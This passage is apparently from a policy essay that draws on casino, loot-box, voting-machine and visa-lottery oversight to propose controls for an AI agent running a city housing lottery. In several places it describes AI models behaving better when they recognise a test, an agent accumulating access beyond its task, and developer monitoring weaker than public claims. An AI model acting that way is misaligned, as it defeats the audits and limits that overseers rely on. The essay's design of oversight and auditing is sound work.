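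Accounts differ on who first noticed the scheme. In June 2014, accountants at a St. Louis casino saw that several machines had paid out more than they took in, without any major jackpots (Las Vegas Sun, *Russians engineer a brilliant slot machine cheat*, 2017). The US attorney in the case instead credited a Missouri police corporal working for the state's gaming regulator (Riverfront Times, *How St. Louis Casinos Busted a Russian Crime Ring Targeting Slot Machines*, 2017). In California, surveillance staff noticed a player who kept one hand in a bag while he won repeatedly (Fountain, *Russian Gang Helps Casino Owners Discover Slot Machine Flaw*, 2017).

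Investigators estimated that one trip could earn about $100,000 and that the team made 15 to 20 trips, which would total $1.5 million to $2 million. OODA Loop reported that Aristocrat said it could find no defects in the games and that regulators had approved its machines against "rigid regulatory technical standards". If the machines met those standards, the standards were too weak. Schneier, in *Hacking Slot Machines by Reverse-Engineering the Random Number Generators*, called the vulnerability easy to fix, since any secure encryption algorithm or hash function could have supplied the numbers. But replacing machines costs money, and many casinos kept the older ones.

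In October 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged 31 people over poker games, held outside licensed casinos, that were allegedly rigged with altered shuffling machines. The machines could read the cards and passed this information to members of a cheating team, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *31 Defendants, Including Members and Associates of Organized Crime Families*. *Poker Indictment Puts Spotlight on $10,000 Card Shufflers* (Schuetz, 2025) reported that the shufflers were DeckMates, a commercial model made by Light & Wonder.

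*Prosecutors in sprawling mob gambling case* (DeStefano, 2026) reports that six defendants had pleaded guilty by June 2026. Others have pleaded guilty since. Law360's *Ex-NBA Coach's Rigged Poker Game Trial Pushed To 2027* reports that several more are due to stand trial in March 2027. The case is weak evidence about certification because the games were illegal and no regulator was inspecting the shufflers. It does suggest that certifying a model of machine means little if nobody checks the individual machine on the table.

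### What laboratory tests found

Routine laboratory tests exposed none of the nine cases. In the Tipton, Game King and Mark VI cases, the first sign was a suspicious win, payout or prize claim. Informants exposed American Coin and the bingo programmer, and players exposed both poker sites. An attempted prize claim and a colleague's investigation exposed Harris. A police investigation exposed the shuffler case, but prosecutors did not describe how it began.

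But a list of scandals is an unfair test of laboratories. When a laboratory finds a fault before approval, the manufacturer fixes it and nobody hears about it, so the list leaves out the laboratories' successes. Many of the cheats also used methods that testing a new product could not detect. Harris altered machines in casinos, for example, and the poker cheats misused access to the running system.

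The Game King and Mark VI cases are better evidence against relying on laboratories, because the weaknesses were in the machines' ordinary software. Reviewers missed the Game King weakness, and the Mark VI weakness apparently met the standards of its time. The Tipton case suggests that testers can miss deliberate tampering too. If a program misbehaves on only two days of the year, a tester who runs it on one random day has about a 1 in 180 chance of picking one of them. Reading the code carefully would have been much more likely to reveal the tampering.

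The sample also omits undetected cases, which cannot be reliably counted. Dennis Nikrasch, a convicted slot cheat, said that he and others took about $40 million a year from Nevada casinos, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat who won millions to tell all to Nevada*. Nikrasch was offering to tell regulators what he knew, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. Even so, the known cases probably overrepresent cheats who won too much or trusted the wrong person, because someone who rigged one modest prize and then stopped might never be caught.

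Whether anyone notices cheating also depends on who loses the money. Casinos have accountants and cameras to find out why a machine is losing money, which helped in the Game King and Mark VI cases. American Coin's machines cheated players, and the company had no reason to investigate its own extra profit. Each player saw only a few losing hands, which looked like bad luck. Poker players could detect cheating more easily because they could watch how their opponents played and share what they saw.

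In the housing lottery, nobody would have a financial reason to look for cheating. The city hands over 200 flats whoever wins, and an applicant who was cheated looks the same as the others among the 4,800 who lost fairly. The city would therefore need to assign someone to look for problems.

### Separation of duties

American Coin and Tipton each controlled too many steps. A city could create the same problem by letting one AI agent check applications, write the selection code, run the draw, send the letters and answer complaints. An error at the start could then pass through every later step, and the agent would be judging complaints about its own work.

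The city should therefore divide these jobs. One team would build the selection tool, another would install it, and an official with no part in the draw would handle complaints. Copies of the same AI model would not count as separate, because they would share the same weaknesses and a second copy might approve the first copy's mistake.

Access also needs regular review. Michael Crump, a slot security consultant, told the Las Vegas Sun that casinos may lose track of which employees can get into their slot software. An AI agent could accumulate access in the same way, for example if an official let it edit the applicant list to fix an urgent problem and forgot to withdraw the permission. Making each permission expire when the draw ends would be safer.

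Automation also removes potential informants. Volk knew about the altered programs because American Coin needed a programmer, and Tipton's colleague in Maine recognised him because they worked in the same field. If an AI agent does most of the work, fewer people will see enough to become suspicious. Someone outside the project should read a sample of the agent's logs, and staff and contractors should be able to report concerns directly to the regulator.

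### Unannounced checks

Inspecting machines in use can work even when the inspector checks only a few. If American Coin had altered 500 of its 1,106 machines, an inspector who compared the software in five randomly chosen machines with the approved version would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding an altered program. If the company had altered 300, checking ten machines would have given a similar chance. The inspector must choose the machines rather than let the company do it, since the company could have offered five unaltered ones.

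Banning writes that in 1952, Nevada state agents found two rigged mechanical slot machines at an inn whose owner had received his gambling licence three months earlier. Time's *Crooked Shake* describes a later case at Lake Tahoe, where agents joined a dice game after a tip about heavy losses. The regulator detected crooked dice and closed the casino.

For an AI agent, these checks should look like ordinary work. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that some AI models misbehave less when they recognise a test. A laboratory that tests an agent only with an obviously fictional list of applicants might therefore see it behave better than it would with real ones.

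An auditor could instead submit realistic test applications while the city's lottery is open. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 10 percent of applications from people with irregular working hours. If the auditor submits 30 such applications, there is about a 96 percent chance that the agent rejects at least one. The auditor would keep a sealed record of the test applications and remove them before the city closes the list, so that no invented person could win a flat.

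### Unlikely winners

The Iowa lottery protected $16.5 million by refusing to pay until it knew who had bought the ticket. The city could similarly confirm each winner's identity and eligibility before handing over the keys. It should also compare the winners with the people who had access to the list, the selection tool or the agent.

One friend or relative among the winners would prove nothing. If 50 relatives of people with access apply for flats, two will win on average in a fair draw. Six or more would win only about 1.4 percent of the time, so that result would justify an investigation. The city could exclude the few people who can affect the draw, but barring all their relatives from housing would be unfair. A better rule would require staff to declare any relatives who apply and have an outsider review those applications.

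Comparing winners across cities might expose schemes that no single city could see, but people can also win repeatedly by chance. Someone with a 4 percent chance in each of three separate lotteries will win all three about once in 15,600 attempts. If 5,000 people entered all three, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one of them won every time. A repeated winner is therefore a reason to check the records before accusing anyone.

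Those records must still exist when suspicion arises. In the Iowa case, almost four years passed between the draw and the tip that identified Tipton. Nevada's 90-day minimum for keeping the results of server checks would have been far too short. The city should keep its applicant list, logs, selection tool and agent instructions for at least five years. If it runs its own copy of the model, it should keep that too, so an investigator can test the version that handled the applications.

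## Licences, testing laboratories and penalties

Keeping records for years helps only if someone has the power to demand and act on them. In gambling, most of that power comes from the licence. Nevada treats a gaming licence as a revocable privilege, so a company has no right to receive or keep one. The 2023 edition of the Nevada Gaming Commission's rules on gaming equipment states this explicitly for companies that link machines across several casinos, which cannot ask a court to review a refusal of that approval.

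### What a licence adds to a fine

A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but a suspended licence stops it from lawfully selling games. In October 2025, Britain's Gambling Commission suspended the software licence of Spribe, a game maker, over concerns that it hosted games on its own servers without the separate licence this requires. The suspension lasted five months, which could easily cost a game maker more than a modest fine. The law firm CMS reports in *Gambling Commission targets software suppliers and operators in latest enforcement round* that the regulator then issued a warning but no fine. CMS suggests that this may be because British law allows fines only when a company breaches a condition of its licence.

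Licensing also covers individuals. Britain had about 19,300 licensed people and 2,179 licensed operators in March 2025, according to *Proposed changes to Gambling Commission fees*. The Gambling Commission (2024) warned the chief executive and chief financial officer of Eaton Gate Gaming for not taking all reasonable steps to keep the company within the rules. Individual licensing gives managers a personal reason to speak up, because they may lose the right to work in the industry.

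In Nevada, a programmer who writes gambling software as a contractor does not need a licence, but under the 2023 rules the Commission can investigate contractors. If it finds one unsuitable, every manufacturer must stop working with them, and no new machine containing their code can be approved. Machines already in use can lose their approval if the same concerns apply. A company whose AI model runs inside another firm's housing agent would be in much the same position.

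Manufacturers and laboratories sign their statements under penalty of perjury, which makes a deliberate lie a crime. A laboratory vouches for a product only to the best of its "knowledge and belief", so an honest mistake is not perjury.

### How Nevada registers a laboratory

Nevada's rules for private laboratories come from a 2011 law, which the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Proposed Amendments to Regulation 14* (2012) put into effect. A 2013 bill, the Nevada Legislature's *SB9*, extended registration to the people who own or run a laboratory and made them subject to the same investigation and discipline as gaming licensees.

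A laboratory applies to the Nevada Gaming Control Board, whose Chair can approve or refuse the application. The Nevada Gaming Commission's current rules require the laboratory to show integrity and technical competence in each type of product it wants to test. Unless it tests only games such as new table games, it also needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It must submit its test scripts and staff qualifications, and agree to cover the state's costs if someone sues Nevada over the laboratory's work.

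Nevada's independence rules bar a testing laboratory, its staff and its owners from having a financial interest in any maker or operator of gambling products, even one that does no business in the state. None of them may help to design or program a product. A tester who recently worked for a manufacturer must wait a year before testing anything they worked on there.

A laboratory may sell advice to manufacturers if the advice does not suggest, even indirectly, how to design a product. That limit is hard to apply. If a laboratory tells a manufacturer that a display would fail because the odds are shown in type too small to read, it has more or less told the manufacturer how to fix the display.

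The Board approves the laboratory's test methods and has "immediate and unfettered access" to its premises. The laboratory must report any serious problem it finds after certifying a product, and any improper attempt to influence its work. It must also consult the Board before testing a new technology for it, so it could not invent a test for an AI agent on its own. The Chair can revoke a laboratory's registration. If the Commission finds a laboratory unsuitable, products it certified may lose their approval too.

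### The manufacturer pays the tester

The manufacturer or operator pays the laboratory a fee that the two negotiate without the regulator. This creates a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Nevada forbids manufacturers from improperly influencing a laboratory, but a manufacturer can still take its next product to another laboratory.

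Having several laboratories also gives a manufacturer several chances to get a faulty product passed. Suppose each of two laboratories would wrongly pass a faulty machine 10 percent of the time. A manufacturer willing to try the second if the first failed the machine would get it passed 19 percent of the time, if the laboratories' mistakes were independent. Nevada bars a laboratory from using or referring to another laboratory's results on a product that the Board has not yet approved. The rule makes each laboratory do its own work, but read literally, it also stops the second laboratory from taking the first one's failed test into account.

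The regulator could solve both problems by choosing the laboratory and paying it from a standard charge on manufacturers. Nevada law already lets the Board charge manufacturers and laboratories for inspections, up to the actual cost, according to Justia's *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022). A cheaper option would be to have a second laboratory retest a random 5 percent of certified products. If a laboratory had wrongly passed 20 products, the retests would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them.

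### The first laboratory that Nevada disciplined

In 2018, the testing company GLI became the first laboratory that Nevada had disciplined, according to KNPR's *Gaming Testing Company Agrees To Settlement In Control Board Case* (2018). The case concerned Pulse Arena, an electronic table game system from the Slovenian company Interblock. GLI had certified the system in 2016.

The Board's complaint alleged that GLI certified the product before integrating it with a separate system from another manufacturer, IGT. GGB News' *GLI Pays Settlement in Nevada* reported that GLI also allegedly breached confidentiality rules by giving Interblock sample reports it had written for other manufacturers. *Nevada Gaming Commission Fines New Jersey-Based Company $150,000* (Roedel, 2018) described a more basic failure of independence, reporting that GLI never did the required independent testing and worked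 with the developer to improve parts of the system before certifying it.

KNPR and GGB News reported a payment of $125,000, but Roedel reported $150,000. The settlement also let regulators inspect the company three times a year.

GLI accepted the allegations as part of the settlement, but its lawyer said the company might well have won on some counts. He or she added that GLI had evaluated more than 8,500 projects for Nevada in six years, so one bad case meant an error rate of about 0.012 percent. That figure would be right only if the Board had checked every project thoroughly. If it had closely re-examined just 85 of them and found one failure, the estimated rate would be about 1.2 percent.

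GLI's general counsel told the Commission that "The Nevada Gaming Control Board is our client". The company does depend on regulators' trust, since its certificates are worthless if regulators stop accepting them, but manufacturers pay its fees. The payment to Nevada was less than $15 for each project GLI had evaluated there, so the extra inspections may have mattered more than the money.

KNPR described GLI as one of two companies that test and certify gambling products. With so few alternatives, revoking GLI's registration would delay new machines across the industry, so a threat to revoke it is hard to believe. The same problem could arise if most cities' agents relied on models from two or three AI companies.

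### Fines in Nevada and Britain

Most Nevada cases end in a settlement. The Board files a complaint, the company's lawyers negotiate, and the Commission approves or rejects the result, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Here are the highest fines imposed by Nevada Gaming Commission*. In 2018 the Commission rejected a $250,000 settlement with the sports betting company CG Technology, which later paid $1.75 million. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *CG Technology settles with Nevada regulators* reported that the charges included paying 1,483 bettors incorrectly, taking bets from outside the state, and taking bets after events had finished.

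Nevada's large recent cases had little to do with whether games were fair. In April 2025, MGM Resorts agreed to pay $8.5 million over its dealings with illegal bookmakers and weak controls on money laundering, according to CasinoVendors' *The Nevada Gaming Control Board and MGM Resorts enters Stipulation for Settlement*. Later that year, Caesars paid $7.8 million in a case involving one of the same bookmakers. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that this was the fifth-highest fine in the state's history. The Nevada Independent's *Not a sunny day for our industry* reports that the Commission approved another money-laundering fine. The record is still the $20 million that Wynn Resorts paid in 2019 for failing to act on allegations of sexual misconduct against its former chairman, who denies harassing anyone.

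By a rough count of its enforcement news headlines, Britain's Gambling Commission (2026) announced 24 fines or settlements with gambling businesses between January 2024 and 23 October 2026, stating the amount of each.

| Year | Announcements | Total | Clearly about the design of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | £6.6 million | None |
| 2025 | 15 | £21.5 million | One, for £240,000 |
| 2026, to 23 October | 7 | £12.4 million | One, for £122,835 |

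The two design cases account for 0.9 percent of the money. Two more cases concerned fairness more broadly, involving unfair terms and delayed withdrawals rather than how the games worked. The headlines rarely give the cause, so other cases might also have involved a game fault.

The larger cases mostly involved money laundering and customer care. Platinum Gaming's £10 million penalty covered both, according to Focus Gaming News' *Gambling Commission fines UK gambling operator £10m*. Evolution, which supplies games to online casinos, paid £4.75 million after the regulator found its games on unlicensed sites, and CMS reported that the breaches concerned its money-laundering controls. QuinnBet paid £609,104. Its failures included missing the warning signs when one customer placed 11,500 bets in two days (SBC News, 2026), an average of one every 15 seconds around the clock.

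The Gambling Commission fined Petfre, which runs Betfred's website, £240,000 over the design of its slots. Some celebrated losses as wins or failed to show the player's net position, according to the Commission's *£240,000 fine for Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited* (2025). Petfre had paid £2.87 million in 2022 over customer care and money laundering, and it paid another £900,000 over customer care in June 2026. The regulator found further customer care failures during an assessment in May and June 2024, according to CMS, so the 2022 fine evidently did not prevent them.

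Many smaller cases don't make headlines. The Gambling Commission's *All regulatory actions* lists 70 actions from January 2024 to 1 September 2025. Of these, 37 involved a payment, 18 were only warnings, 14 revoked a licence and one was only a suspension. Only one of the revoked licences belonged to a company; the other 13 belonged to individuals. The list doesn't give the reasons for the actions, and some of the smaller penalties may have concerned games.

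### Slots that ran too fast

The other design case was against the slot maker Stakelogic. The Gambling Commission's *Stakelogic BV Public Statement* (2026) explains how a simple fault escaped testing. On 28 May 2025, the company discovered that its game Tiger Temple 88 let players start a new spin after 1.97 seconds, although the British minimum is 2.5. At full speed, a player could make about 1,827 spins an hour instead of 1,440. With £1 bets and an RTP of 94 percent, the extra spins would cost the player about £23 an hour on average.

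Stakelogic left the game running for two days until it had a fix, then reported the fault. The regulator asked how widespread the problem was, and the company retested every game it offered in Britain. By October, five months after the first discovery, it had found 15 more games that ran too fast, by between 0.001 and 0.675 seconds. It then disabled all its British games.

Stakelogic's staff had been timing its games with a stopwatch. Many of the games were too fast by 0.042 seconds or less, which is much shorter than a person's reaction time. A program that recorded the start of each spin would have measured this easily. The Gambling Commission's enforcement director said in *Stakelogic BV to pay £122,835 for running slots too fast* (2026) that it was "unacceptable that Stakelogic were relying on a manual stopwatch".

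Stakelogic paid £122,835 and contributed to the cost of the investigation. The regulator gave it credit for cooperating and for disabling its games, but criticised it for not immediately suspending Tiger Temple 88 or checking whether the stopwatch had caused other errors.

### Why there are so few fairness cases

One explanation is that deterrence works. A manufacturer that rigged a game would risk its licence and its approvals in many places, often for someone else's profit. Suppose a slot machine takes 4,800 bets of $1 a day and the manufacturer secretly lowers its RTP by 1 percentage point. The casino, which already makes money from an honest machine, would make about $17,500 more a year, but a manufacturer that had sold the machine outright would gain nothing directly.

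Britain's Gambling Commission collected £4.2 million in penalties in the year to March 2025, down from £7.2 million a year earlier, according to SBC News (2026). The Commission called the fall one of several "potentially positive indicators" in its *Annual report 2024 to 2025*. Its compliance activities more than doubled over the same period, to over 9,700, so the fall does not simply reflect less checking.

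The other explanation is that regulators miss many faults. Some of Stakelogic's games broke a rule that anyone with a screen recording could have checked, and the regulator learned of it only because the company reported itself. Money laundering is easier to find in some ways, because it leaves bank records and other agencies look for it. The MGM case, for instance, involved federal prosecutors. A player who gets a slightly unfair game usually has no record of it.

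The number of cases also depends on the regulator. Britain announced no fines between 17 December 2025 and 25 June 2026, and SBC News' *Betfred asserts plan in action after 900k Gambling Commission settlement* (2026) suggested that a change of leadership might explain the gap. Nevada's regulators have reasons to care about the industry's success as well as its honesty. The state's gaming law, as the Nevada Gaming Control Board summarises it, calls for casinos to be "licensed, controlled and assisted". The Board's current chair was previously a chief executive, an unusual path to the post according to The Nevada Independent.

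Companies report faults that regulators do not punish, which complicates both explanations. British companies reported 344 gaming system faults in 2024, yet none of that year's headline penalties clearly concerned a game. The regulator has closed about 985 enforcement cases since 2019, according to the Gambling Commission's *Concluded enforcement cases* (2025), but publishes details only when it uses its formal powers. The small number of fines therefore does not show that faults are rare. Dealing quietly with honest mistakes may even encourage companies to report them.

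Deterrence more plausibly explains the lack of deliberately rigged odds at large companies. Weak detection seems more likely for timing and display rules, which a company can break by accident. Random retesting would give better evidence than counting fines. If a regulator retested 100 randomly chosen games and found no faults, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of all games were faulty.

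For a company that cares only about profit, a fine deters a breach only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. With a 10 percent chance of paying £122,835, any deliberate breach worth more than about £12,300 would be profitable. The possible loss of a licence adds to the expected penalty, so licensing matters even where regulators rarely revoke licences.

### What exists for AI

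The nearest legal equivalent for AI is the conformity assessment in the European Union's AI Act, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public assistance, and the Act's preamble mentions housing assistance. An AI agent that checked applications for subsidised flats would probably fall under these rules, but an ordinary program that drew the winners probably would not, because it contains no AI.

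The provider assesses this kind of system itself. It reviews its own quality procedures and technical documents, then signs a declaration that the system complies. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for certain biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need one. National authorities can later order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

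The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public assistance and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

A company can also seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor checks procedures, such as how the company assesses risks and who is responsible for them. Such an audit could catch problems that product tests miss. At Stakelogic, an auditor who asked how staff timed the games might have learned about the stopwatch years earlier. But the certificate covers the company's management, and a well-managed company can still supply an agent that wrongly rejects applicants.

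Outside researchers sometimes review a developer's safety claims. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

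For that review, Anthropic showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer without them might have reached a more favourable view. Nevada's Board can enter a testing laboratory at any time, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission for access and had no power to stop a model.

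| Method | What it examines | Who examines it | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada approval | A particular version of a machine | A registered laboratory, then the Board | The Board's Chair |
| EU conformity assessment for public assistance | An AI system and its documents | The provider | National authorities |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's procedures | An outside auditor | Nobody, although the auditor's firm can withdraw the certificate |
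| METR's review | A developer's claims about risk | Outside researchers, with the developer's permission | Only the developer |

### Who could oversee the housing agent

None of these methods would give the housing lottery all the oversight a slot machine gets in Nevada. The city could fill some of the gaps with a contract that requires independent tests, access to logs and the right to suspend the agent. But the city wants its lottery to go ahead on time and without embarrassment, so it should not be the only body able to stop the lottery.

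A regional or national body could license the companies that supply such agents. A public audit office would be a reasonable choice, because it already examines city spending and does not run housing lotteries. The office would investigate the supplier's owners and key staff, and could require the company behind the underlying model to answer questions. The licence would have to belong to the supplier, since an AI agent has no money to lose and cannot commit perjury. A named engineer at the supplier and a named city official would sign statements about how the system works.

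An existing gaming laboratory could test the selection tool with the methods it uses for random number generators. It would need help from AI specialists to test how the agent handles applications and letters. The audit office should choose both the laboratory and the specialists and pay them from the licence fee, so that neither depends on the supplier for future work. If 40 cities used the same agent, they could share the cost of testing the common parts, but each city's eligibility rules would still need separate tests.

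The audit office would also need the power to halt a lottery without first going to court, because revoking a licence does little good once 200 households have moved in. The city could wait two weeks after publishing the result before signing any tenancy, so that applicants could check the draw and the audit office could order a correction. If an eligibility error had excluded people, for example, the office could require the city to restore them and rerun the draw with a new public random value.

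Fining the city would mostly take money from taxpayers, including some of the applicants for the flats. It would be better to fine the supplier, make it pay for the new draw, and suspend its licence after serious or repeated failures. Suspension would be easier here than in the casino industry, because officials could check the applications themselves and use an ordinary program for the draw while the agent was out of service.

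## Rules for chance outside casinos: video games, voting machines and public lotteries

Governments have used parts of casino oversight outside casinos, usually one or two controls at a time. Several countries make video game companies publish their odds, and Nevada once asked its slot machine engineers to compare voting machines. The United States awards some visas by lottery, and Poland uses a computer to assign judges to court cases at random.

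### Loot boxes and published odds

A loot box is a random reward in a video game, such as a costume or a weapon, that players can often buy with real money. *What are the odds?*, a study of games in Britain, gives the example of a reward with a 0.0008 percent chance of appearing in a box that costs £2.50. A player would need to open 125,000 boxes on average to get it, at a cost of £312,500.

Most loot boxes fall outside gambling law because the rewards have no official cash value. For the same reason, a regulator cannot calculate a return to player or set a minimum for it. A regulator can still make companies publish the chance of each reward, as mainland China has done since 2017. This requirement goes further than casino rules in one respect, because Nevada lets a manufacturer keep the odds of a jackpot secret unless they are longer than 1 in 100 million.

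Leon Xiao, a researcher at City University of Hong Kong, has studied compliance in several countries, examining about 100 of the highest-grossing iPhone games in each study. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) compares the rates shown in the table.

| Country | Basis of the rule | Date of the check | Games with loot boxes that published odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Specific law | Mid-2020 | 95.6% |
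| Mainland China | Specific law | Early 2024 | 96.9% |
| South Korea | Specific law, just in force | March to April 2024 | 84.4% (76 of 90) |
| United Kingdom | Industry self-regulation | Mid-2021 | 64.0% |
| Netherlands | General consumer law | Mid-2024 | 34.9% (30 of 86) |

Specific laws seem to work better than industry promises, although the checks took place in different years. The rates also overstate disclosure, because the researchers mostly examined the most obvious loot box in each game. When they looked more closely at Chinese and British games, less prominent boxes often had no published odds.

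A strict rule achieves little if nobody enforces it. Belgium treats paid loot boxes as illegal gambling, but its regulator lacked the resources to enforce the ban. In 2022, 82 percent of the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games still sold loot boxes.

Companies can also publish odds in a confusing way. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) describes how the game Apex Legends lists a 24.8 percent chance of at least one item that is "epic or better". That figure includes a 7.4 percent chance of a legendary item, the top category, so the chance that a player's best item is epic is 17.4 percent. Counter-Strike's approximate odds are public in China, where the law requires them, but in countries without such a law the game shows players only the rarity categories.

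### South Korea's disclosure law

From 2017, South Korea relied on the video game industry to regulate itself. The industry's monitor regularly reported that more than 90 percent of games complied. It also published the names of those that did not, and Dota 2 stayed on that list for over five years.

In January 2024, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon ₩11.6 billion, about $8.9 million, over its game Maple Story. Internal documents showed that the company had deliberately given players false odds, according to Xiao and Park. The misconduct had happened many years earlier.

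A law requiring games to disclose loot box odds took effect on 22 March 2024. To test compliance, Xiao and Park played each of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games for up to an hour and examined the first loot box they found. Of the 90 games with loot boxes, 76 published odds, but only 31 made them reasonably easy to find. Fifty-four gave the chance of each individual item, as the law requires. In one football game, the button for the odds led to an error page.

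The Game Rating and Administration Committee, which normally sets age ratings, monitors the most popular games and investigates complaints. In the law's first 100 days it reviewed 1,255 cases and asked for corrections in 266. Companies had made 185 of those corrections by early July. At the committee's request, the culture ministry issued formal orders in five of the remaining cases. All five orders were against foreign companies, and none of the companies had complied.

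The maximum fine for ignoring an order was ₩20 million, or about $14,500. Nexon's fine, under consumer law, was 580 times as large. The committee admitted that it would struggle to apply Korean law to companies abroad, so it planned to ask Apple and Google to remove those companies' games from the Korean app stores.

A casino regulator avoids much of this difficulty by requiring a licence before anyone can sell a machine. South Korea lets companies release a game first and corrects the odds afterwards. As Xiao and Park point out, a short-lived game could make its money before the regulator acted, and its owner could then release another under a different company name.

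South Korea has since strengthened its rules. Since October 2025, large foreign game companies have had to appoint a domestic agent, which gives the regulator someone in the country to deal with. Punitive damages have been available since August 2025, according to Shin & Kim's *South Korea is Expected to Tighten its Loot Box Probability Disclosure Laws* (2026). In March, the law firm expected the rules to tighten further.

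The United States has no law specific to loot boxes and has relied on consumer protection law. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission reached a $20 million settlement with HoYoverse, the company behind Genshin Impact, over sales to underage players, KoreaGameDesk reports.

South Korea's rules also have a gap that an AI regulator should avoid. If a game gives players a few free entries to a dungeon and then charges for more, the committee treats any loot boxes won there as free, even on paid entries, so the company doesn't have to publish their odds. Xiao and Park call this illogical and warn that it encourages companies to make their loot boxes more complicated. A rule that covered only a city's final housing draw would have a similar gap if the agent also chose at random which late applications to accept.

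### Are the published odds true?

The compliance studies checked whether games published odds, but not whether the odds were correct. This is the main difference from casino oversight, in which a laboratory reads the code and calculates the odds itself. Players evidently distrust the odds, since 49 percent of the complaints to the Korean committee alleged that companies had manipulated the odds or published false ones.

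A single player can rarely prove that a game's advertised odds are false. Suppose a game advertises a 1 percent chance of a rare sword, but the true chance is 0.5 percent. A player who opens 100 boxes has a 61 percent chance of getting no sword. If the advertised odds were true, that would still happen 37 percent of the time. If players pooled the results of 10,000 boxes, they would find about 50 swords instead of the expected 100, a difference that luck could not plausibly explain. But players who feel cheated are more likely to share their results, which could bias the sample.

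The company already has complete records of every box. Xiao and Park suggest that the law could have required companies to share these records for auditing. That would resemble Britain's monitoring of online casino games and cost much less than having a laboratory read the code of every game.

Published odds give a regulator a definite claim to enforce, much like the sworn description of a slot machine in Nevada. Nexon's offence was publishing false odds. There is less evidence that published odds protect players from overspending. In a survey of Chinese players who had seen them, about 20 percent said they spent less as a result and about 10 percent said they spent more. The rest reported no change.

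The city's promise that every applicant has a 4 percent chance would also be a published probability. It would help applicants hold the city to account, but someone would still have to test the selection tool.

### Slot machine engineers examine voting machines

In 2003, while Nevada was choosing electronic voting machines for the next year's elections, Secretary of State Dean Heller asked the Nevada Gaming Control Board to test the security of competing machines from Diebold and Sequoia. Marc McDermott, who led the Board's electronic services division, concluded that Diebold's machine "represents a legitimate threat to the integrity of the election process", according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Heller*. The report described Sequoia's machine as more secure.

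Heller chose Sequoia and said he trusted the engineers' judgement, but the report was not his only reason. The Las Vegas Sun's *Voting machine vendor to be named* reported that Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, already had about 3,000 Sequoia machines, and that Heller had been leaning towards the company before he released the test results. He also required a printed record that voters could check, which made Nevada the first state to do so, according to the Sun's *Firm picked for voting machines*.

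The engineers' experience was useful because voting machines and slot machines share some risks. An insider could alter the software in either without the user noticing. But the engineers compared two products, which is a weaker check than certifying one against a written standard, because the better of two machines can still be insecure. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada avoids voting-machine controversy* reported that a later University of California study criticised machines from three makers, including Sequoia.

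A 2004 newspaper editorial, reposted by LinuxSecurity as *Gambling on Voting*, argued that the state protected gamblers better than voters. The editorial, which followed a visit to the Board's laboratory, noted that Nevada kept copies of all gambling software and constantly spot-checked machines in casinos. Voting machine makers called their software a trade secret and resisted giving it to the states that bought their products.

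The comparison was fair at the time, though its first point has weakened now that manufacturers no longer have to send Nevada their software.

Voters also gained a way to catch errors, since they know which candidate they chose and can spot a wrong name on the printed record. Slot machine players lack this protection because they cannot know which number the RNG should have produced. Housing applicants cannot tell from a letter whether the draw was fair, but they can check whether a printed copy of their application has the right income and family size.

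### The visa lottery of 2011

The US diversity visa lottery had almost 15 million entries for its 2012 programme. The State Department posted the results on 1 May 2011, but blocked access four days later after people complained that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days of the 30-day entry period. By then, about 22,000 winners had seen their results, according to the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court. The Department cancelled the results on 13 May and blamed a programming error.

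*Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (Geisel, 2011), by the State Department's deputy inspector general, explains what went wrong in that year's visa lottery. For years, the Department had successfully used a commercial statistics program to put entries in random order. In November 2010, its technology office decided to replace it with a program written by a contractor. A coding error made the order non-random, and 98 percent of the winners came from the first two days of entries. The program also selected several members of the same families.

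The contractor had tested whether each region had the correct limit and whether the total number of winners was right, but nobody tested whether the selection was random. The same company wrote, tested and installed the new program. The Department had its own independent testing team, but the technology office did not involve it. The office also did not tell the contractor that ran the old program about the new one, so that contractor was still preparing to use the old program.

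A tester could have revealed the error by running the program on past entries and checking just ten winners. Even if a fifth of all applicants had entered on the first two days, a fair program would choose all ten winners from those days only about once in 10 million trials. The faulty program would have done so about 82 percent of the time if it behaved as it did in the real draw.

The lottery had clear legal rules and a purpose-built computer program, but it lacked two basic casino controls. Nobody outside the contractor tested the final outcomes, and nobody had to approve changes to a working program. Commit-reveal would not have replaced those controls, because it can confirm results from a faulty program as easily as results from a fair one.

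The Department still had all the entries, so it could correct the error by running the draw again. CBS News reported that the lottery selects about 90,000 winners, so the average applicant had a 0.6 percent chance. At that rate, only about 130 of the 22,000 people who had seen a winning result would win the new draw. Some of the 22,000 sued, but a federal court dismissed the case in July 2011.

### How Poland assigns judges

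Since January 2018, Poland's Ministry of Justice has used a computer system called SLPS to assign court cases to judges at random. This is supposed to stop anyone from choosing a friendly judge. The system must also share out the work evenly, so judges do not all have the same chance of getting each case.

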